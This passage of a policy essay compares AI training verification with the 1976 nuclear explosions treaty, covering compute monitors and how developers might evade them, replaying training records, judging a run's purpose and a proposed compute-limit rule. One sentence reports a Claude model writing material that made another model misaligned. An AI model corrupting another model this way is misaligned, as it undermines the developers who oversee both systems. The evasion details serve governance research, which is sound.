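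| Kimpson and colleagues (data-centre meter) | At least 96 percent of training detected within five minutes | At least 87 percent of runs detected within a day |

The results are better than the early warning suggested. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and the best way to avoid the data-centre meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train small models to the same standard.

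But the evidence comes from small or artificial settings. Both external probes monitored a single chip, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari used more kinds of chip, but their method relies on readings from hardware the developer controls, so it would need protection against tampering.

False alarms could also be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor also depended on the inspector's reference recordings of approved work. If the developer secretly trained a model during those recordings, the monitor could later miss training without any sign of failure.

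None of these methods identifies the kind of training. Kimpson and colleagues write that the data-centre meter detects a periodic schedule, "not training itself", so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. Baker and colleagues consider this sort of classification too coarse for rules that prohibit specific types of development. Two runs with the same model and settings but different data would probably produce almost identical power readings.

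Even the distinction between training and use may become less helpful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models can become more capable by using more compute when they answer, with no change to their weights. Developers also use finished models to write training data and do research. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre did no training would therefore not have ruled out capability development there.

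### Repeating parts of the training record

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check a training run after it has finished. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and the developer would keep enough information about the run to prove how those weights were produced.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) developed this into a protocol. The developer hands over a training transcript, which includes the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector repeats the declared training from one intermediate version and compares the result with the next version in the transcript. The two should match closely but perhaps not exactly, since chips can round numbers differently each time.

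Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so inspectors would repeat a random sample of segments. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the inspector repeats *n* of them, then

chance of repeating at least one false segment ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the segments are false, repeating 60 chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. If the 30-billion-weight run has 1,000 segments, this check takes about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 percent of the computation in the original run.

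The calculation assumes that an inspector who repeats a false segment will recognise it as false. A developer might be able to construct a record that passes the inspector's check for training that never happened. The 2023 protocol included tests against every attack published by then, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed better tests for faked records among the unsolved problems.

A genuine match would show that the declared training produced the declared model. It would not rule out a second, undeclared run, so inspectors would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time. An accurate record can also be consistent with several purposes. For example, OpenAI could have given inspectors a perfect transcript of the biology run it used to test gpt-oss, but the transcript would have been the same if it had planned to sell the resulting model.

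### Evidence of purpose in the run itself

The closest thing to a test of purpose in Baker and colleagues' plan is a "sanity check", in which the inspector asks whether a declared activity makes sense given the organisation's aims and incentives. Their example is a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. They treat such checks only as a supplement, and a company with a plausible research programme would pass.

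Training data is more informative, because it shows what the run teaches. Thousands of conversations in which an assistant explains why it won't blackmail anyone suggest alignment training, while hacking puzzles suggest an effort to improve hacking. But an inspector can't tell from the data whether a run is elicitation training or an attempt to build a dangerous model, since both need examples of the dangerous skill. Data that looks harmless can also have harmful effects, as Anthropic found when a Claude model wrote material that made another model misaligned.

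The most revealing data may also be a tiny part of the total. One of Anthropic's larger datasets on blackmail would add only about 0.003 percent to the data for the 30-billion-weight run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might verify a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because breaking the stricter rule takes only a small amount of compute.

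In reinforcement learning, the inspector can also examine the program that scores the model's attempts. If it rewards working software, the run develops programming ability, whatever the project is called. If it rewards honest answers, the declaration of safety work is more believable. But an inspector can misread the rewards without knowing why they were chosen. In a test of gpt-oss, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests in order to measure the worst case, which would look alarming to someone who didn't know the purpose.

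A developer who trains a model to measure its dangers should also have a plan for measuring them. The inspector could ask for a test plan dated before the run, scores from before and after it, and evidence that someone used the results to make a decision. If these are missing, the stated purpose is doubtful. Producing them would be weaker evidence in favor of that purpose, because companies run many of the same tests on models they intend to sell.

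The developer's handling of the weights after training is probably the best evidence of purpose. Keeping a dangerous model locked away fits a declaration of risk assessment much better than selling it or using it to build a successor. But inspectors get this evidence only after the run, when it is too late to prevent it.

An inspector would also find it hard to confirm that a model has not been used. At two bytes per weight, the 30-billion-weight model takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so the inspector can't easily verify that the developer has deleted every copy. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each output, confirming which model produced it. If the security held, these certificates could reveal later use on monitored chips, but not use on other chips or what the researchers had learned from the run.

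### Protecting the developer's secrets

Observers at a peaceful nuclear explosion could measure its yield without seeing the explosive, but an inspector checking training data or rewards needs to examine what companies most want to protect. The 2023 protocol for training transcripts assumed that the inspector could see the data and weights and would keep them safe.

One possible solution is a security feature called Confidential Computing. The developer and the inspector agree on a testing program, then each supplies encrypted data that only this program can use. The chip runs the program and signs the result. The inspector might learn only that the model passed, and the developer might never see the test questions.

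The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. The technology is not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined government. According to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related security features in 2024.

Another option is a separate set of computers that both sides guard. The inspector would supply and run the machines, while the developer would control what left the building. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes cryptographic methods for certifying statistical properties of training data without revealing individual examples. A developer might prove that less than 1 percent of the text concerned virology.

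Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. That seems achievable for questions a program can answer, such as whether a run exceeded a compute limit. It is less likely for purpose, because someone judging whether a research plan is sincere would want to read it, ask follow-up questions and look at the results. Baker and colleagues accept that testing by people creates more confidentiality problems than testing by a fixed program.

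### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know why a company carried out a run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, including the one in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Seven include on-site inspectors, and five would protect whistleblowers. None lists a separate test of purpose, though several would require approval before training, and the approval process could include such a test.

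Inspectors on site can count chips, check the meters for tampering, and look for hidden rooms. They could also interview the people who chose the data, designed the rewards and received the results, then compare their accounts. A false story is harder to maintain when many people know the truth. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 on Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini.

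Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately see some of what their company has declared, so that they can recognise a false claim. Employees could report false claims at regular meetings with inspectors, and financial rewards would encourage them to do so. These programmes could start sooner than most of the technical checks because they need no new hardware.

Nobody has measured how reliably such methods would detect a violation in AI training, and Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. A government could share the secret with only a small, carefully chosen group. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI agents take over more of the research.

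Another problem is that honest witnesses may not know a project's purpose. A researcher could truthfully describe a project as safety work while executives planned to use its findings in a product, or before they had formed such a plan. Interviews are therefore better for exposing a story that employees know is false than for determining how a company will eventually use its results.

### Would expert reviewers agree?

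An inspectorate could give the evidence to a panel of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence of how consistently such experts judge safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

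The researchers' initial preferences between proposals agreed only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterward. Agreement reached 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence.

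For the final test, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these choices. A more direct comparison gave 83 percent, but it covered only 50 of the pairs. Both figures come from relatively clear cases, so a panel that had to decide every case would probably agree less often.

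These results are only indirect evidence of how well a panel could judge purpose. The researchers judged the quality of proposals, all of which were about safety, and no developer was trying to mislead them. Some questions of purpose would be easier, such as whether a plan to improve a commercial coding model is safety research. A real panel could also question the developer and spend longer on each case.

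The study still gives reasons to use several reviewers, record how confident they are, and decide in advance what happens when they are unsure. AI reviewers might expose fewer secrets to people, but the best model in the August study matched the researchers' choices only 60 percent of the time.

In 17 percent of cases, researchers disagreed because one of them had misread the proposal, a mistake that a careful panel could correct. The most common cause, at 23 percent, was different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Reviewers would need to make the same kind of prediction to decide whether a safety method would also help build more capable models.

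## What would the same rule look like for AI training, and where would it fail?

An AI version of the 1976 rule would set one compute limit for every training run and allow capability development only at declared sites, however good the reason. It would handle some difficult cases fairly well, including elicitation training, because nobody would have to decide whether the developer was sincere. But unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run leaves behind a model, and a run at an undeclared site produces no shock that other countries could detect. Better training methods would also weaken a fixed compute limit.

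### Published comparisons

No published work appears to apply the PNE Treaty's rule on development testing to AI, so the AI rule below is new and meant as an illustration.

The closest published work is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which draws lessons from nuclear inspections for checking rules on AI training. It mentions the PNE Treaty briefly, as an example of on-site inspection and data exchange. The study covers how to detect violations, not how to decide which explosions count as peaceful. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control.

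Other writers have drawn on different treaties. The draft by Scher and colleagues cites the 1974 treaty limiting nuclear weapon tests, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention among its models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, on subjects from early attempts to control the atomic bomb to domestic safety regulation.

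Many critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues this on the ground that AI is a general-purpose technology. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. This is a good objection to comparing AI with nuclear power, but a much weaker one to comparing it with peaceful nuclear explosions, because the negotiators of 1976 couldn't find a clear line either. Hatz also points out that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

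### The rule, part by part

| PNE Treaty and agreed statement | AI version |
|---|---|
| At most 150 kilotons for any single explosion, the same as for weapon tests | At most 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run, whatever its declared purpose |
| At most 1,500 kilotons for a group explosion, with observers by right above 150 | At most 10²⁵ FLOP for a group of related runs, with inspectors by right above 10²⁴ |
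| Development testing of any nuclear explosive only at weapon test sites | Capability development of any model only at declared sites |
| No facilities, instruments or procedures related only to weapon testing | No tools or procedures that serve only capability development in an exempt run |
| Advance notice of purpose, date, yield and place | Advance notice of purpose, starting model, data, code, compute and plans for the weights |
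| A joint commission that can discuss unclear cases | A joint body that can send an unclear case to a declared site |

An exempt run is one the developer declares to be something other than capability development. It may take place outside the declared sites and under lighter supervision, but its compute limit is no higher, so a false declaration would never make a larger run lawful.

The rule has to specify which compute counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that people disagree about whether to include training after the main run, or the compute used to run the finished model. Here the limit covers all training of the same model since the rule took effect, because otherwise a developer could split a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP into ten stages and call each one a separate run.

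The rule on place also needs a minimum size. The 1976 version applies to explosions of every size, which is reasonable because private individuals don't set off nuclear explosions. But many people train small AI models at home, so the AI version exempts runs below 10²² FLOP. It still covers a small run if the starting model was trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, because a little more training can bring out dangerous abilities in a strong model. Nobody could enforce that part for models whose weights are already public.

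Capability development means work that makes a model, or the methods for building models, better at the tasks the limit is meant to control. The 1976 rule covers work on a cleaner explosive for canals, and the AI version likewise covers a run that makes a model better at biology, whether the developer wants to sell the model, design vaccines or measure a risk. Inspectors would still have to judge what the run trains the model to do, but they could determine much of that from the data and the rewards, without knowing the developer's purpose.

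Advance notice is useful even when the developer lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Baker gives an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite and said it was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the agency concluded was very likely a secret reactor. An AI developer that declared a study of deception and then bought a large set of programming tasks would create a similar contradiction.

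The 1976 notice period of at least 90 days would be too long for AI research. Scher and colleagues would instead require the training code, the data and a compute estimate before a monitored run begins, and let inspectors approve small changes in advance. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of their draft, treats 30 days without a reply as approval, although the inspectorate can extend the deadline.

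The joint body would have an easier job than a court, because it would not have to stop a run it had doubts about. If its members couldn't agree within, say, two weeks, the run would move to a declared site. An honest developer would lose some time and convenience but could still do the research.

### Four runs under the rule

Suppose a laboratory gives a fixed model 10,000 biology and programming problems and scores its answers. The model's weights don't change, so this is not a training run, and neither the compute limit nor the location rule applies.

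The case is harder if the laboratory saves the best answers, because another model could be trained on them. But other researchers need them to check the scores, so saving them does not serve "only" capability development. The word "only" leaves the same gap here as in the agreed statement. A better rule would let the laboratory keep the answers but treat any later training on them as capability development.

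In the second case, an evaluator uses 10²² FLOP to train an existing frontier model on dangerous biology tasks, in order to find out how much help it could give an attacker. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, this pays for

10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ tokens,

or about 17 billion. The run uses only 1 percent of the compute limit, but it is capability development because it teaches the model a dangerous skill. The evaluator may therefore do it only at a declared site. That is a sensible place for it, since the run leaves behind a model that somebody has to guard.

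A rule based on compute alone could miss this run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an evaluator who stayed just below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, no matter how capable the starting model was.

Next, a developer declares a "scaling study" of 20 models, each trained from scratch with 8 × 10²² FLOP, to learn how abilities change with size. The total is

20 × 8 × 10²² = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

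Each run uses 8 percent of the limit, but together the runs exceed it by 60 percent. If the study is treated like a group explosion, it may go ahead because the total is below 10²⁵, and inspectors may attend because the total is above 10²⁴. The study must take place at a declared site because its results show how to build larger models. This applies even if the developer mainly wants to predict when models will become dangerous.

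The inspectors' most important task would be to confirm that the runs are separate. If each run started from the weights that the previous one had produced, the developer would be training one model with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit. The inspectors could check for this by comparing the weights at the start of each run with those at the end of the others. American officials had a similar worry in 1976 about one large explosion hidden in a group of small ones.

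The PNE Treaty's definition of a group would work less well for AI training. The treaty groups explosions that are close together in time and place, but the lessons from a training run are still useful months later and in another country. A developer could spread a study over a year or several companies so that its runs didn't count as a group. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a run distributed across firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster. A yearly total for each developer and its partners would probably work better than a time window, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention limits what a country may acquire in a year.

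AI training also probably does not need such a generous group limit. The Soviet Union wanted group explosions because a canal requires many explosions in a row, whereas a scaling study could often use fewer or smaller models. Scher and colleagues are stricter, because their definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many models to compare settings such as size and learning speed. If the scaling study counted as such a search, the whole 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as one run and break their limit.

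In the last case, a company pretrains a new frontier model with 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP at a declared site. It then plans 8 × 10²² FLOP of alignment training to make the model honest and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent over the limit, so the company would not be allowed to complete the alignment training as planned.

Alignment training would need to count toward the compute limit, because otherwise a company could describe the last part of its ordinary training as alignment. Stopping a company at the limit from making its model safer looks perverse, but the company knew the limit before it started and could have used less compute for pretraining. To keep companies from using all their compute for pretraining, the advance notice could require them to reserve a share for alignment.

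The alignment training might also be capability development, depending on its content. Training on examples of honest advice probably wouldn't count, but training on users' preferences might, since scores for preferred answers tend to rise with general ability. The joint body could leave the question undecided and keep the run at the declared site, where the model already is. Calling the run alignment training would not help a company whose pretraining had already broken the limit.

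### The weights remain after the run

The 1976 rule had to control only explosions, but a training run leaves weights that people can keep using. Daley writes that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

The AI rule would need to keep the weights from capability development at the declared site until the joint body agreed to release them, a requirement with no counterpart in the agreed statement. Inspectors would also need to be able to act during the run. Scher and colleagues would let the inspectorate request intermediate copies of the model and pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities, powers that the 1976 observers did not have.

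These additions resolve much of the objection when developers cooperate, but a single theft could defeat them. The most capable models would be easier to guard if they were kept at a few known sites, but thieves would also know where to look. A rule that restricts only location is therefore weaker for AI than it was for nuclear explosives.

### Better methods weaken a fixed limit

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs would loosen over time, unlike the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on explosions, because the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, after four years a lawful run could match one that would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. The trend may be faster, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international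 AI agreement*, which explains the numbers in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that even a compute limit below the level in common use would not pause AI development.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. Cutting it to a third each year would bring it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. But this would rule out more and more harmless work, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The rule on place would help a little, because inspectors at the declared sites would see some new methods early, though not those that researchers worked out on paper or in very small runs.

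Changing the limit would also be difficult politically. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any formal condition for raising it, whatever its purpose. Others might try to keep the limit after it had stopped being useful. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The PNE Treaty also put off a hard question by leaving explosions above 150 kilotons for a later agreement, but its limit stayed effective while the parties waited.

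The compute limit would also not affect abilities that models gain by using more compute when they answer questions, so it can't be the only control for long. The equal limit was the PNE Treaty's main safeguard, so the weakening of the compute limit is the most serious objection to the comparison.

### Allowed runs teach developers about forbidden ones

To plan a large training run from small ones, developers measure how prediction errors fall as compute grows, then extend the curve to sizes they haven't tried. MIRI warns that these forecasts are hard to translate into what a model will be able to do, and that they assume the methods and data stay the same. If controls on research succeeded, methods would change less and the forecasts would be more reliable, which would help both governments setting the limit and anyone planning to break it.

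The PNE Treaty tolerated the same weakness, partly because weapons designers could lawfully learn more at a test site. In AI, knowledge alone does not produce a large model. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would still occupy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month at 40 percent of their full speed, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it.

This reply works only while the agreement lasts. A country could spend years on lawful scaling studies, withdraw, and begin a large run with most of the planning done. Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That might give other countries time to assemble their chips into a working data centre, but not to repeat years of experiments. A yearly cap on capability development would reduce the withdrawing country's advantage, but it would also hold back some honest research.

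Lawful runs could also teach developers how to get the same result below the limit, making a forbidden run unnecessary. The rule on where runs take place can only slow this down. Preventing it would take direct restrictions on research, which go well beyond anything in the PNE Treaty.

### AI has no test sites

The negotiators of 1976 could require development testing to take place at existing weapon test sites, which were few, remote and known to both governments. Data centres are much less distinctive. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector looking for capability development there could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers in a crisis.

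Governments could declare data centres and then designate a few of them as sites for capability development, preferably separate from military work. Scher and colleagues would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days, and countries would update their lists at least every 90 days. This is ambitious but not unprecedented, since the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

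The nuclear record suggests inspections at declared sites can work well. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those safeguards, which were not designed to find them. After the Iraqi case, governments gave the agency more authority to investigate suspicious places outside declared sites.

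Undeclared AI training would be harder to find than an undeclared nuclear explosion. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors would therefore depend more on chip tracking, informants and visits to suspected sites. Scher and colleagues' proposal provides for such visits within 24 hours, but the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

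The rule on where training may happen would be least reliable for small runs. Sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²², which is enough for the elicitation training described above. Large violations would be fairly easy to find, but a small team could make an existing model more dangerous almost anywhere.

How much of this uncertainty to accept is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven, and that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. Negotiators on AI might likewise keep the limit on large runs and give up controlling where small ones take place.

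### Some safety research needs large models

An equal limit would stop a developer from training a larger model to study problems that smaller models don't have. How much research this would prevent depends on the limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a strict limit on training compute, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest limit would allow much more safety research, but also much more capability development.

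Under a limit of 10²⁴, researchers could still study the large models that already exist. MIRI's version would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those above the limit, and do some limited retraining. Researchers could not study more capable successors, but if the limit worked, nobody would be building them. Such research is urgent in large part because people expect companies to build those models anyway.

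The argument is less convincing when governments want to know whether they can safely raise the limit, because they might then need evidence from a model above it. The other version of the draft would let two-thirds of a governing council approve an exception for safety evaluations. Any such exception would make a false label useful again, because a developer who obtained one could learn how to build a larger model.

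A joint run would be less risky. The governments could conduct it at a declared site, publish the safety results and share control of the weights, so that no single developer gained a private lead. But critics could fairly say that the governments were jointly developing the thing they had agreed to limit. The same criticism applies to the joint programme of peaceful explosions that American officials considered in 1977.
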